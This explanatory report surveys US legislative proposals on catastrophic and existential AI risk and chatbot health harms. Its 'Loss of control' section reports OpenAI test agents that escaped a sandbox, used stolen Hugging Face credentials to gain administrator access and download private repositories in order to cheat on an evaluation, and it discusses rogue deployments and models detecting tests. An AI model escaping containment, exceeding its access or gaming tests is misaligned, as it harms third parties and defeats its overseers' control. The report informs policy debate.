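# Legislative Proposals to Restrict AI Systems That Could Cause Existential or Serious Health Harm

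## What are these bills, and how did they come about?

Since 2024, US lawmakers have written a series of bills to prevent artificial intelligence from causing death or damage on a very large scale. The bills range from requiring AI companies to publish a safety plan to permanently banning superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks. Nearly all of them address catastrophic risk, a legal term that often means the risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than 1 billion dollars in damage. Many supporters also worry about existential risk, the possibility that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Other bills, with a different history, deal with chatbots that harm the health of a single user. By early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of the catastrophic-risk bills, but the legislatures of California, New York and Illinois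 had passed milder ones.

### Frontier models and training computation

The catastrophic-risk bills apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract or explain a chemical reaction, unlike a program that only reads X-rays. Lawmakers need a test that a company can apply before anyone knows what a new model can do, and most have chosen training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts its training data well. The usual threshold is more than 10^26 operations, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of federal and state texts.

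Engineers estimate the number of operations as C ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. The factor is six because each token requires about two operations per parameter when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program calculates the correction. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data would just exceed the 10^26 threshold (6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 1.02 × 10^26). Training it would take roughly four months on 10,000 chips that each sustain a quadrillion operations a second.

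A developer can calculate this number in advance, which makes it convenient for a statute. But it measures the computation used to train a model rather than the model's danger, and better methods can produce the same ability with less computation. Several bills also consider company size, reserving their heaviest duties for a "large frontier developer", which is a company that has trained a frontier model and has annual revenue above $500 million.

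### Drafts, bills and laws

Much of what newspapers call AI legislation is not yet a bill. Members of Congress publish discussion drafts to collect comments, and these drafts have no legal standing. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released one on June 4, 2026. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) presented it as a way to gather reactions before formal introduction. The first page of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) has the words "discussion draft" in brackets and blanks for the bill number and official purpose.

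A bill formally exists once a member introduces it. The chamber then numbers it and sends it to one or more committees, and most bills go no further. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which grew out of their June draft, became H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026 and went to two House committees. LegiScan's bill-tracking entry, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed no further action as of September.

A bill becomes law when both chambers of Congress pass the same text and the president signs it, or when two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. Few AI bills get that far. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list dated August 3, includes only one enacted measure, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which concerns sexual images published without the subject's consent.

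Bills also expire if Congress doesn't pass them by the end of its two-year term, and sponsors must then start again. Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office* (2024) on December 19, 2024, and it expired two weeks later. The next Congress begins on January 3, 2027, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), so the federal bills of 2026 will soon expire too unless they pass. California's legislature opened a new two-year session on December 7, 2026, so the bills its members introduced that day still have most of two years to pass.

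### SB 1047 and its veto

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was the first bill of this type to reach a governor's desk. In its final form, it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, guard the model against theft, and build in a way to halt the training run and every copy under the developer's control. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits and incident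 reports within 72 hours, protected whistleblowers, and let the state attorney general sue.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, supported the bill, as did Elon Musk and several advocacy groups, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Anthropic at first asked for changes. After legislators dropped a planned state agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, along with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several of California's Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. OpenAI argued that rules on such risks belonged in federal law. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li feared that developers might stop publishing open-weight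 models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, if the law held them responsible for what other people did with the copies.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out models by size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so, and that the bill could therefore give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

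The objection applies to any computation threshold, yet exactly one year later Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's successor bill, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not require developers to be able to shut down their models, undergo audits or withhold dangerous models. SB 1047's heavier duties probably mattered to the veto at least as much as the flaw in its threshold.

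### From disclosure laws to the bills of 2026

Between the two bills, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report favoured transparency over direct control. SB 53 follows that approach by requiring large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. New York's legislature had passed a somewhat stricter bill, the RAISE Act, and Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline* reported in December 2025 that Governor Kathy Hochul wanted to replace the bill's text with SB 53's wording. She signed it that month on the understanding that legislators would amend it. Illinois went further with SB 315, which adds independent audits. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* covered its passage in May 2026, and by July 10 Global Relay's *Illinois imposes transparency and safety standards on frontier AI* (2026)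 treated its standards as state law.

The federal government was moving in the opposite direction. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order had required developers to report on their largest training runs, but Donald Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, describes a shift in priority from managing AI's risks to winning a race with China. A few members of Congress disagreed. In September 2025, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that the Energy Department test every model above a computation threshold before it went on sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

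The federal position shifted after Anthropic announced a breakthrough in its Mythos model's cybersecurity skills in April 2026. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to share new models with the government before release and stated that it was not intended to create mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration's actions since April amount to a licensing regime.

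Obernolte and Trahan published their draft two days after the order. It would have written the states' disclosure rules into federal law, added audits twice a year, and stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. It would also have given a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates advanced models. Zweifel-Keegan pointed out in *A view from DC*, a column for privacy professionals, that the draft relied on private auditors and gave no federal agency the power to block a model's release.

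Events then pushed the proposals towards stronger measures. When the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, a Republican co-sponsor, Erin Houchin, referred to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders about the summer's incidents and asked for binding standards set by the government rather than the companies. A week later, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled the bill to ban superintelligence. In October, *Politico* published a draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

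Three stronger texts followed within weeks: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws standing. The June draft differed on the last two points. The change has reduced Republican support. Three Republicans sponsored the July version of the FRONTIER Act, but Obernolte has not formally joined the revision. Of the three new texts, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

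California's legislators went further still on December 7, 2026, when they introduced more than a dozen AI bills, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews two of the bills, supports both, and judges one of them, SB 27, to be well outside what politicians would have considered a year earlier.

### Five tools

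These proposals draw on five tools, which differ in who makes the decision and at what point in a model's life.

Bills based on disclosure and audit let the developer decide whether to release a system. They require it to write a safety framework, which is its plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks, and to tell the public or a regulator what it has found. An auditor may check the developer's claims. Under some bills, that auditor is an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the government.

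Under pre-release approval, a model cannot go on the market until a public authority permits it. This works only if the tests used to make that decision can detect the danger.

Emergency shutdown applies to a model that already exists, and it involves both the developer's technical ability to stop the system and a government order to do so. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, starts with the technical ability. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to remain able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Neither that ability nor a government order would stop an open-weight model once other people have copies of it.

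Limits on development apply before a dangerous model exists. A legislature can ban a type of system, as Sanders proposes, or slow the work that leads to it. Proposals to slow the work usually target recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems with less and less human involvement. California's SB 27 would cap the computing power that developers may devote to AI research, and the state's SB 11 would impose a moratorium.

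Liability applies after the harm has occurred. A court can make the developer pay damages or, under one of the new California proposals, convict it of a crime. The threat of these penalties is meant to make companies careful beforehand, but it works poorly for the largest disasters because no company could pay for them.

Most bills combine several of these. SB 1047 itself joined audits, a shutdown capability and liability, and SB 53 kept only disclosure.

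### The separate line of health bills

A serious health harm is death or grave physical or mental injury to a person. A chatbot that encourages one teenager to commit suicide causes such a harm, but one that falls far below a threshold of 50 deaths. Bills on such cases developed separately from the frontier bills. They mostly have different sponsors, and they use different remedies, such as age checks and notices that the user is talking to a machine. The Future of Privacy Forum lists five major federal chatbot proposals. Zweifel-Keegan found it unsurprising that the June draft omitted children's safety provisions, because the House Energy and Commerce Committee was already handling those in a separate package. That package, the KIDS Act, passed the House on June 29, 2026, which is further than any federal frontier bill has advanced.

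### The main bills

The table gives the latest reported status of each measure as of December 8, 2026. The dates are those of introduction or first publication.

| Measure | Lead sponsors | Date | Status | Main tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Wiener | February 2024 | Vetoed September 2024 | Audit, shutdown, liability |
| SB 53 (California) | Wiener | January 2025 | Law since September 2025 | Disclosure |
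| RAISE Act (New York) | Bores, Gounardes | March 2025 | Law since December 2025 | Disclosure |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | September 2025 | Introduced | Pre-release approval |
| GUARD Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | October 2025 | Introduced (as of August 2026) | Chatbot age checks |
| KIDS Act | Guthrie | 2026 | Passed House June 2026 | Chatbot notices to minors |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Bipartisan | 2026 | Passed May 2026; reported as law in July | Disclosure and audit |
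| Great American AI Act | Obernolte, Trahan | June 4, 2026 | Discussion draft | Disclosure and audit |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Obernolte, Trahan | July 23, 2026 | In committee | Disclosure and audit |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Moran | July 23, 2026 | Introduced | Emergency shutdown |
| Superintelligence ban | Sanders | September 23, 2026 | Unveiled | Limits on development |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy | November 19, 2026 | Outline, then discussion draft | Approval, limits, liability |
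| MONITOR Act | Schiff | December 3, 2026 | Introduced | Pre-release approval |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | By December 4, 2026 | Published | Audit, power to block |
| AB 1 (California) | Bauer-Kahan, Rivas | December 7, 2026 | Introduced | Disclosure and audit |
| SB 27 (California) | Becker | December 7, 2026 | Introduced | Limits on development |

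## Is the danger established well enough to justify a law?

Sponsors of the frontier bills fear three kinds of catastrophe. A model could help someone make a biological weapon. Attackers could use a model to break into the computer systems behind power, water or banking. A developer could lose control of a model that acts against its instructions. The evidence is uneven, as *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) notes. In each case, researchers have seen some of the steps that would lead to catastrophe and are projecting the rest.

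### Biological weapons

Judging by tests, AI can already replace much of an expert's advice. In one test of practical virology questions, the leading model outperformed 94% of the specialists. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether beginners could make use of such knowledge. Fifty-seven novices worked on hard biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also tried four of the problem sets without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three. Nearly nine in ten participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

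The results were different in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The others had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques. The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that together stand in for producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

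This does not prove that AI is useless to a beginner. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. At growing cells, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74, meaning AI makes success less likely, to 2.62.

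Hong and colleagues suggest that the large advantage in desk-based tasks shrank in the laboratory because novices often cannot tell when a model's advice is wrong, and because people learn manual skills better by watching someone. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Neither trial tested the models in use at the end of 2026, which are far more capable. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. But their participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would have to.

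Developers also test their own models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, records that several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This is weaker than evidence that the models do help. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the review also found substantial uncertainty about how much the models increase real-world danger, given the practical obstacles to making such a weapon. In November, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* cited a stronger warning from an international group of experts, who believe that AI's growing skill at tasks such as pathogen design is lowering the expertise needed for misuse. Their warning is a judgement about where the technology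 is heading, and an attack of this kind is still a projection.

### Attacks on infrastructure

There is more direct evidence that AI can carry out cyberattacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that accounts of criminals and other attackers using AI have become more frequent and more detailed. In mid-2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to trusted partners. It had already asked Anthropic to restrict two models because of their hacking ability (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, in *AISN #77*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety).

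More worryingly, the government announced in December that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. *AISN #87* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI then confirmed they had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. Banking and software updates depend on cryptography, so an attacker who found such a weakness first could do damage in many places at once. In this case, the developers found the weaknesses and told the government.

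Mass casualties from a cyberattack are still a projection. An attacker would have to turn network access into lasting physical damage, for example to a power grid, and the operators would have to fail to restore service in time. Tests of hacking skill measure only what the attacker can do.

### Loss of control and the Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case of AI systems acting against their developer's wishes began inside OpenAI in July 2026, and OpenAI described it in a long technical report that August. The company was measuring how well two models could exploit software flaws: GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public, and a more capable research model that it never intended to release. Many copies of the models worked as agents, programs that pursue a task through many steps on their own. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability,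 and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them.

Starting on July 8, the agents used a previously unknown flaw in supporting software to reach the public internet. There they found login details belonging to users of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Between July 11 and 13 they ran their own code on Hugging Face's production systems, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure, and downloaded four private code repositories.

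The agents were trying to cheat on the test and had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent. It later found that training had also sometimes rewarded models for getting around restrictions, which made them more likely to try it again.

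OpenAI missed early warnings. A monitoring tool flagged related activity on June 27, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16, before either company knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on July 20 and stopped the evaluations. By July 23 it had reportedly shut down everything that used the research model's family, but on July 29 it found and shut down one more version.

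*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an outside inquiry by the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. They counted about 1,200 cooperating agents, 700 of which joined the attack, and found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. METR and Redwood agreed a narrow scope with OpenAI and did not assess the company's safeguards.

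The OpenAI incident shows that AI agents can escape an environment their developer thought was secure and defeat another company's defences, and that the developer may not notice for days. *AISN #79* reports that Anthropic's agents had also broken into companies from internal environments (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

The attack is much weaker evidence of existential danger. OpenAI says the agents were trying to pass a test and that the attack ended once people intervened. It calls the attack an "outlier scenario". OpenAI's later experiments suggest that the instructions and controls around its public products can make such attacks more than a hundred times rarer. That is reassuring about the products, but less so about research models, which developers often run without those controls.

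An AI system could threaten humanity's future only if it could keep running while people tried hard to stop it and had enough power over the physical world to do permanent damage. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the first condition at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR judged that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not yet make one highly robust against security measures. It expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. The companies took part voluntarily, could withdraw without public notice, and could redact their own confidential information. METR had better access than outsiders usually get, but an inspector with legal powers would not have had to accept those terms.

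OpenAI (2026) disclosed the July incident on July 21, and two days later Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu warned in his office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) that powerful systems can "go rogue" or "even resist human intervention". The incident is better evidence that systems can go rogue than that they can resist human intervention.

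The sponsors of California's December bills worry more about future AI systems. Newsweek reported that Thomas Woodside, whose organisation Secure AI Project sponsors two of the bills, told followers that full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027, though he acknowledged great uncertainty. If AI systems began to improve themselves quickly, the limits that METR found in early 2026 would be a poor guide to what the next generation could do.

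### What expert surveys can tell a legislator

Nobody can measure how often AI causes extinction, so estimates come from asking people. In the best-documented survey, conducted in 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%. One version of the question asked for the probability of progress in AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

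The survey's response rate was 15%, and worried researchers might have been more likely to take part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's lead researcher replies that the invitation did not mention risk. Respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that a few activists did not drive the result, but it also gives less reason to trust the number, since people who have barely considered a question are unlikely to know the answer. The *FAQ* also says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable.

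The answers depend heavily on who is asked. Harvard researchers put nearly the same question to people at a public event about the existential risk of AI. Before the event began, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which attributes the gap partly to the self-selected audience.

In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI kills all humans in the next decade above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of chatbots on human feedback, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). In a survey of AI researchers, more than half favoured slowing or stopping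 frontier development (Sandle, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, 2026). That result shows legislators what many researchers want, but it does not give them a probability of catastrophe.

### The sceptical case and the reply

In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that these percentages sound scientific although no data supports them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed this objection at length. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but extinction through AI has no such record and no accepted theory from which to calculate its probability. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the published probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy.

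Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* also disputes the scenario behind the numbers. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change almost everything. They argue that a model's ability gives it little power until organisations build products around it, test them and trust them with important decisions. Each of those stages takes time and gives people a chance to correct mistakes. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by improving computer security, than restrict who can build powerful models. They argue that such restrictions would concentrate the technology in a few companies and leave everyone more exposed if the restrictions failed.

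Some of the evidence from 2026 fits this view well. The laboratory trial found the kind of gap between test scores and practical results that Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. Hugging Face's security team, using its own AI tools, stopped the July attack before OpenAI knew that its models were involved, as OpenAI acknowledged. But the attack came from inside a developer, during testing, and involved a model that no customer had ever used. This exposes a weakness in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because slow adoption gives no protection against what a model does before anyone adopts it.

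Another complaint, reported in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, is that talk of extinction diverts attention from discrimination, invasions of privacy and other harms that AI already causes. That effect is hard to see in Congress, where a bill on children and chatbots passed the House while the federal frontier bills stalled.

Supporters of regulation reply that proof of the worst harms may come only when the disaster happens. Even ordinary evidence arrives late. The laboratory trial began in June 2025, and its results appeared the following February, when developers already had newer models. Safety tests are also becoming harder to interpret because models increasingly recognise when someone is studying them, a problem that the international report emphasises, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*. Bengio, who chairs that report, told the publication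 that "we're starting to see empirical evidence" of the risks.

The argument about waiting is too broad on its own, since it would justify a law against any disaster someone could imagine. It is stronger here because several of the steps have already happened. AI Impacts adds that legislators cannot avoid guessing about the future, because deciding to do nothing also rests on a guess.

### How much precaution would the estimates justify?

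A rough calculation shows which disagreements matter. Suppose a disaster has probability p in a given year and would cause a loss L, and a law reduces that probability by a fraction r at a yearly cost C. The law is worth having if p × r × L is greater than C, which means p must be greater than C ÷ (r × L).

The table applies this to two imaginary laws: a light one that costs $50 million a year, perhaps for reports and audits, and a heavy one that costs $50 billion a year, mostly through delayed products. Both reduce the risk by a tenth, which is purely an assumption. The table counts only American lives, each valued at $13 million, which is close to the figure US agencies have used in recent years to assess regulations.

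| Disaster | Loss | Yearly probability needed for the light law | Yearly probability needed for the heavy law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage of $1 billion | $1 billion | 1 in 2 | Never justified |
| Pandemic that kills a million Americans | $13 trillion | About 1 in 26,000 | About 1 in 26 |
| Death of all 340 million Americans | $4.4 quadrillion | About 1 in 9 million | About 1 in 9,000 |

Damage of $1 billion is a common legal threshold for catastrophe. Because the light law removes a tenth of the risk, it would break even on such events only if one had a 1 in 2 chance of happening each year. The case for these bills therefore depends on the risk of much larger disasters.

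Even a small risk of a pandemic would justify the light law. The heavy law would be justified only if AI would cause such a pandemic about once every 26 years, and neither trial comes close to establishing that. The trials measured how well novices performed certain tasks. They could not measure how many people want to make a weapon that could cause a pandemic, or how often those people would succeed.

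The surveyed researchers' median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction, spread evenly over a century, is about 1 in 2,000 a year, which is enough to justify either law. The heavy law fails the test if the researchers have overestimated the danger by a factor of five, but the light law would still pass if they had done so by a factor of 4,000. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to the percentages is therefore a serious argument against the heavy law but a poor one against the light law. They favour policies that produce better evidence, such as reporting requirements and protection for whistleblowers.

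The assumption about r is just as important, and nobody has measured it. If the heavy law reduced the risk by 2% instead of 10%, it would not be justified even at the researchers' median estimate. If it drove development towards less careful companies or countries, r would be negative, and a higher estimate of the danger would be a reason to reject the law. A ban on superintelligence therefore needs evidence both that superintelligence is dangerous and that the ban would work. More generally, in calculations of this kind, a tiny probability of a large enough loss can seem to justify almost anything, a problem philosophers call fanaticism.

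Legislators can partly avoid the choice by making the burden depend on what inspectors find. Senate negotiators were considering such an arrangement in September 2026, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Developers would have to show that they were taking reasonable precautions, and the commerce secretary could send government auditors to test their products. The negotiators were also discussing a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a model it considered unsafe. Most companies would then face the lighter burden, and the government would need evidence about a particular model to impose the heavier one. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable", and deciding that would require some view of how likely the disaster is.

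## Which harms and which companies would the bills cover?

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) supplied the definition of catastrophic risk that several later texts adapted. The enacted law covers "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of a few listed things, so a very large harm can still fall outside the law.

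### Size, incident and cause

Legislators changed SB 53's harm threshold before passing it. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier version whose threshold started at more than 100 people but counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", so the state could have added up the victims of a connected series of attacks. The final law lowered the threshold to more than 50 people but counts only harm from a single incident.

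| Text | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | Must the harm come from one event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, earlier version | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | One incident, scheme or course of conduct |
| SB 53, as enacted in September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | One incident |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 4, 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Not specified |
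| FRONTIER Act, text of July 22, 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | One incident |
| Anthropic's draft, leaked October 16, 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | One incident |

The Future of Privacy Forum noticed that the June draft omitted the words "single incident". Obernolte and Trahan put them back in July.

A serious injury counts as much as a death, but the July text of the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan has since revised, does not define "serious injury". It defines property to include intangible property but not the lost value of shares. A cyberattack that cut a company's stock market value by $5 billion but did little other damage would not reach the threshold.

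These definitions set no minimum probability. A risk only has to be foreseeable and material, and the FRONTIER Act does not define "material". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares California's law with a version of New York's RAISE Act. That version was narrower than these definitions because it required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A 1 in 10,000 chance of harm is not probable, but a regulator could well call it material if thousands of people might die.

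The FRONTIER Act lists three causes of harm. A model could help someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, if that help is not publicly available. It could act without meaningful human oversight, either in a cyberattack or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user.

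SB 53's list is similar, but its weapons clause requires "expert-level assistance". Under the FRONTIER Act, the test is instead whether the help was available elsewhere. Elementary help could count if a beginner could not have found it elsewhere, while expert advice copied from a textbook would not. The federal text also adds cyber weapons. Goodwin (2025), a law firm, summarises SB 53 as covering cyberattacks that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. That wording might not cover a criminal who only used a model to write attack software, but the federal wording probably would.

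Both texts exclude publicly accessible information, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. The FRONTIER Act counts information as public only if a similar version is available "from a source other than a foundation model", so a developer could not excuse a dangerous recipe by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same one. The exclusion is harder to apply when a model combines scattered public facts into a workable plan. Each fact would be public, but the plan might not exist anywhere "in a substantially similar form", and courts would have to decide whether the exclusion still applies.

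### No separate definition of existential risk

The FRONTIER Act defines 22 terms, but existential risk is not one of them. The definitions in SB 53 and Anthropic's draft also start at harm to 50 people and have no higher category. Sanders's bill would ban superintelligence outright instead of classifying harms by severity.

The existing definition covers human extinction, which would exceed its threshold of 50 deaths. But it puts a risk of 51 deaths in the same category as a risk of eight billion, and a developer's basic duties do not increase with the size of the possible disaster.

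Existential risk also includes a permanent loss of human control in which few people die. For example, companies and governments could gradually hand their decisions to AI systems until people could no longer take back control. No single incident would have caused this, and perhaps nobody would have been injured. The FRONTIER Act lists evading control as a cause of catastrophic risk, but only if it could contribute to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The bills' central definition could therefore exclude the outcome that worries many of their supporters most.

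### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

The size of a disaster does matter in one other part of the FRONTIER Act, the audits of the largest developers' safeguards. Licensed auditors would judge whether those safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both.

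The most natural way to apply this test is to calculate averages. A model passes if its expected yearly benefit is greater than its expected yearly loss, which is the probability of each possible disaster in a year times the loss it would cause, added up over all the disasters. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an event that kills 10,000 people, the expected loss is one death a year. That is $13 million at the value per life used above for US regulations, and any widely sold model would bring far greater benefits.

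The same arithmetic would allow much larger risks. A model worth $13 billion a year to its users would break even at 1,000 expected deaths a year, equivalent to a 1 in 10 annual chance of an event that kills 10,000 people. A legislature would be very unlikely to knowingly approve that risk.

Averaging also treats very different dangers as equal:

| Yearly probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year | Chance of it happening within ten years |
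|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | About 0.1% |
| 1 in 340 million | 340 million (all Americans) | 1 | About 0.000003% |

When a product kills one person a year, society can compensate the family and correct the product. The disaster in the last row would leave no American alive to correct anything, and the total leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Mowshowitz (2026) makes this objection to comparing AI with workplace or chemical hazards in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He accepts weighing harms against benefits for ordinary dangers, but argues that frontier AI can involve mistakes that nobody can undo.

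The average also does not show how little anyone knows about p. If the true probability in the example were 1 in 100, the model would cause 100 expected deaths a year, but ten years without a disaster would still be about 90% likely (0.99^10), so the auditor could not tell from a clean record which probability was right. Small risks also add up across developers. If ten developers each ran such a model for ten years, with independent risks of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 1%, even though every model had passed.

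The bill's wording creates two other problems. The test counts all of a model's benefits but only its catastrophic risks, so it would leave out deaths in smaller incidents. It also compares only totals, so a model with $13 billion in benefits and $1.3 billion in expected losses would pass even if a $10 million safeguard could halve those losses. Under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the safeguard would be worth buying.

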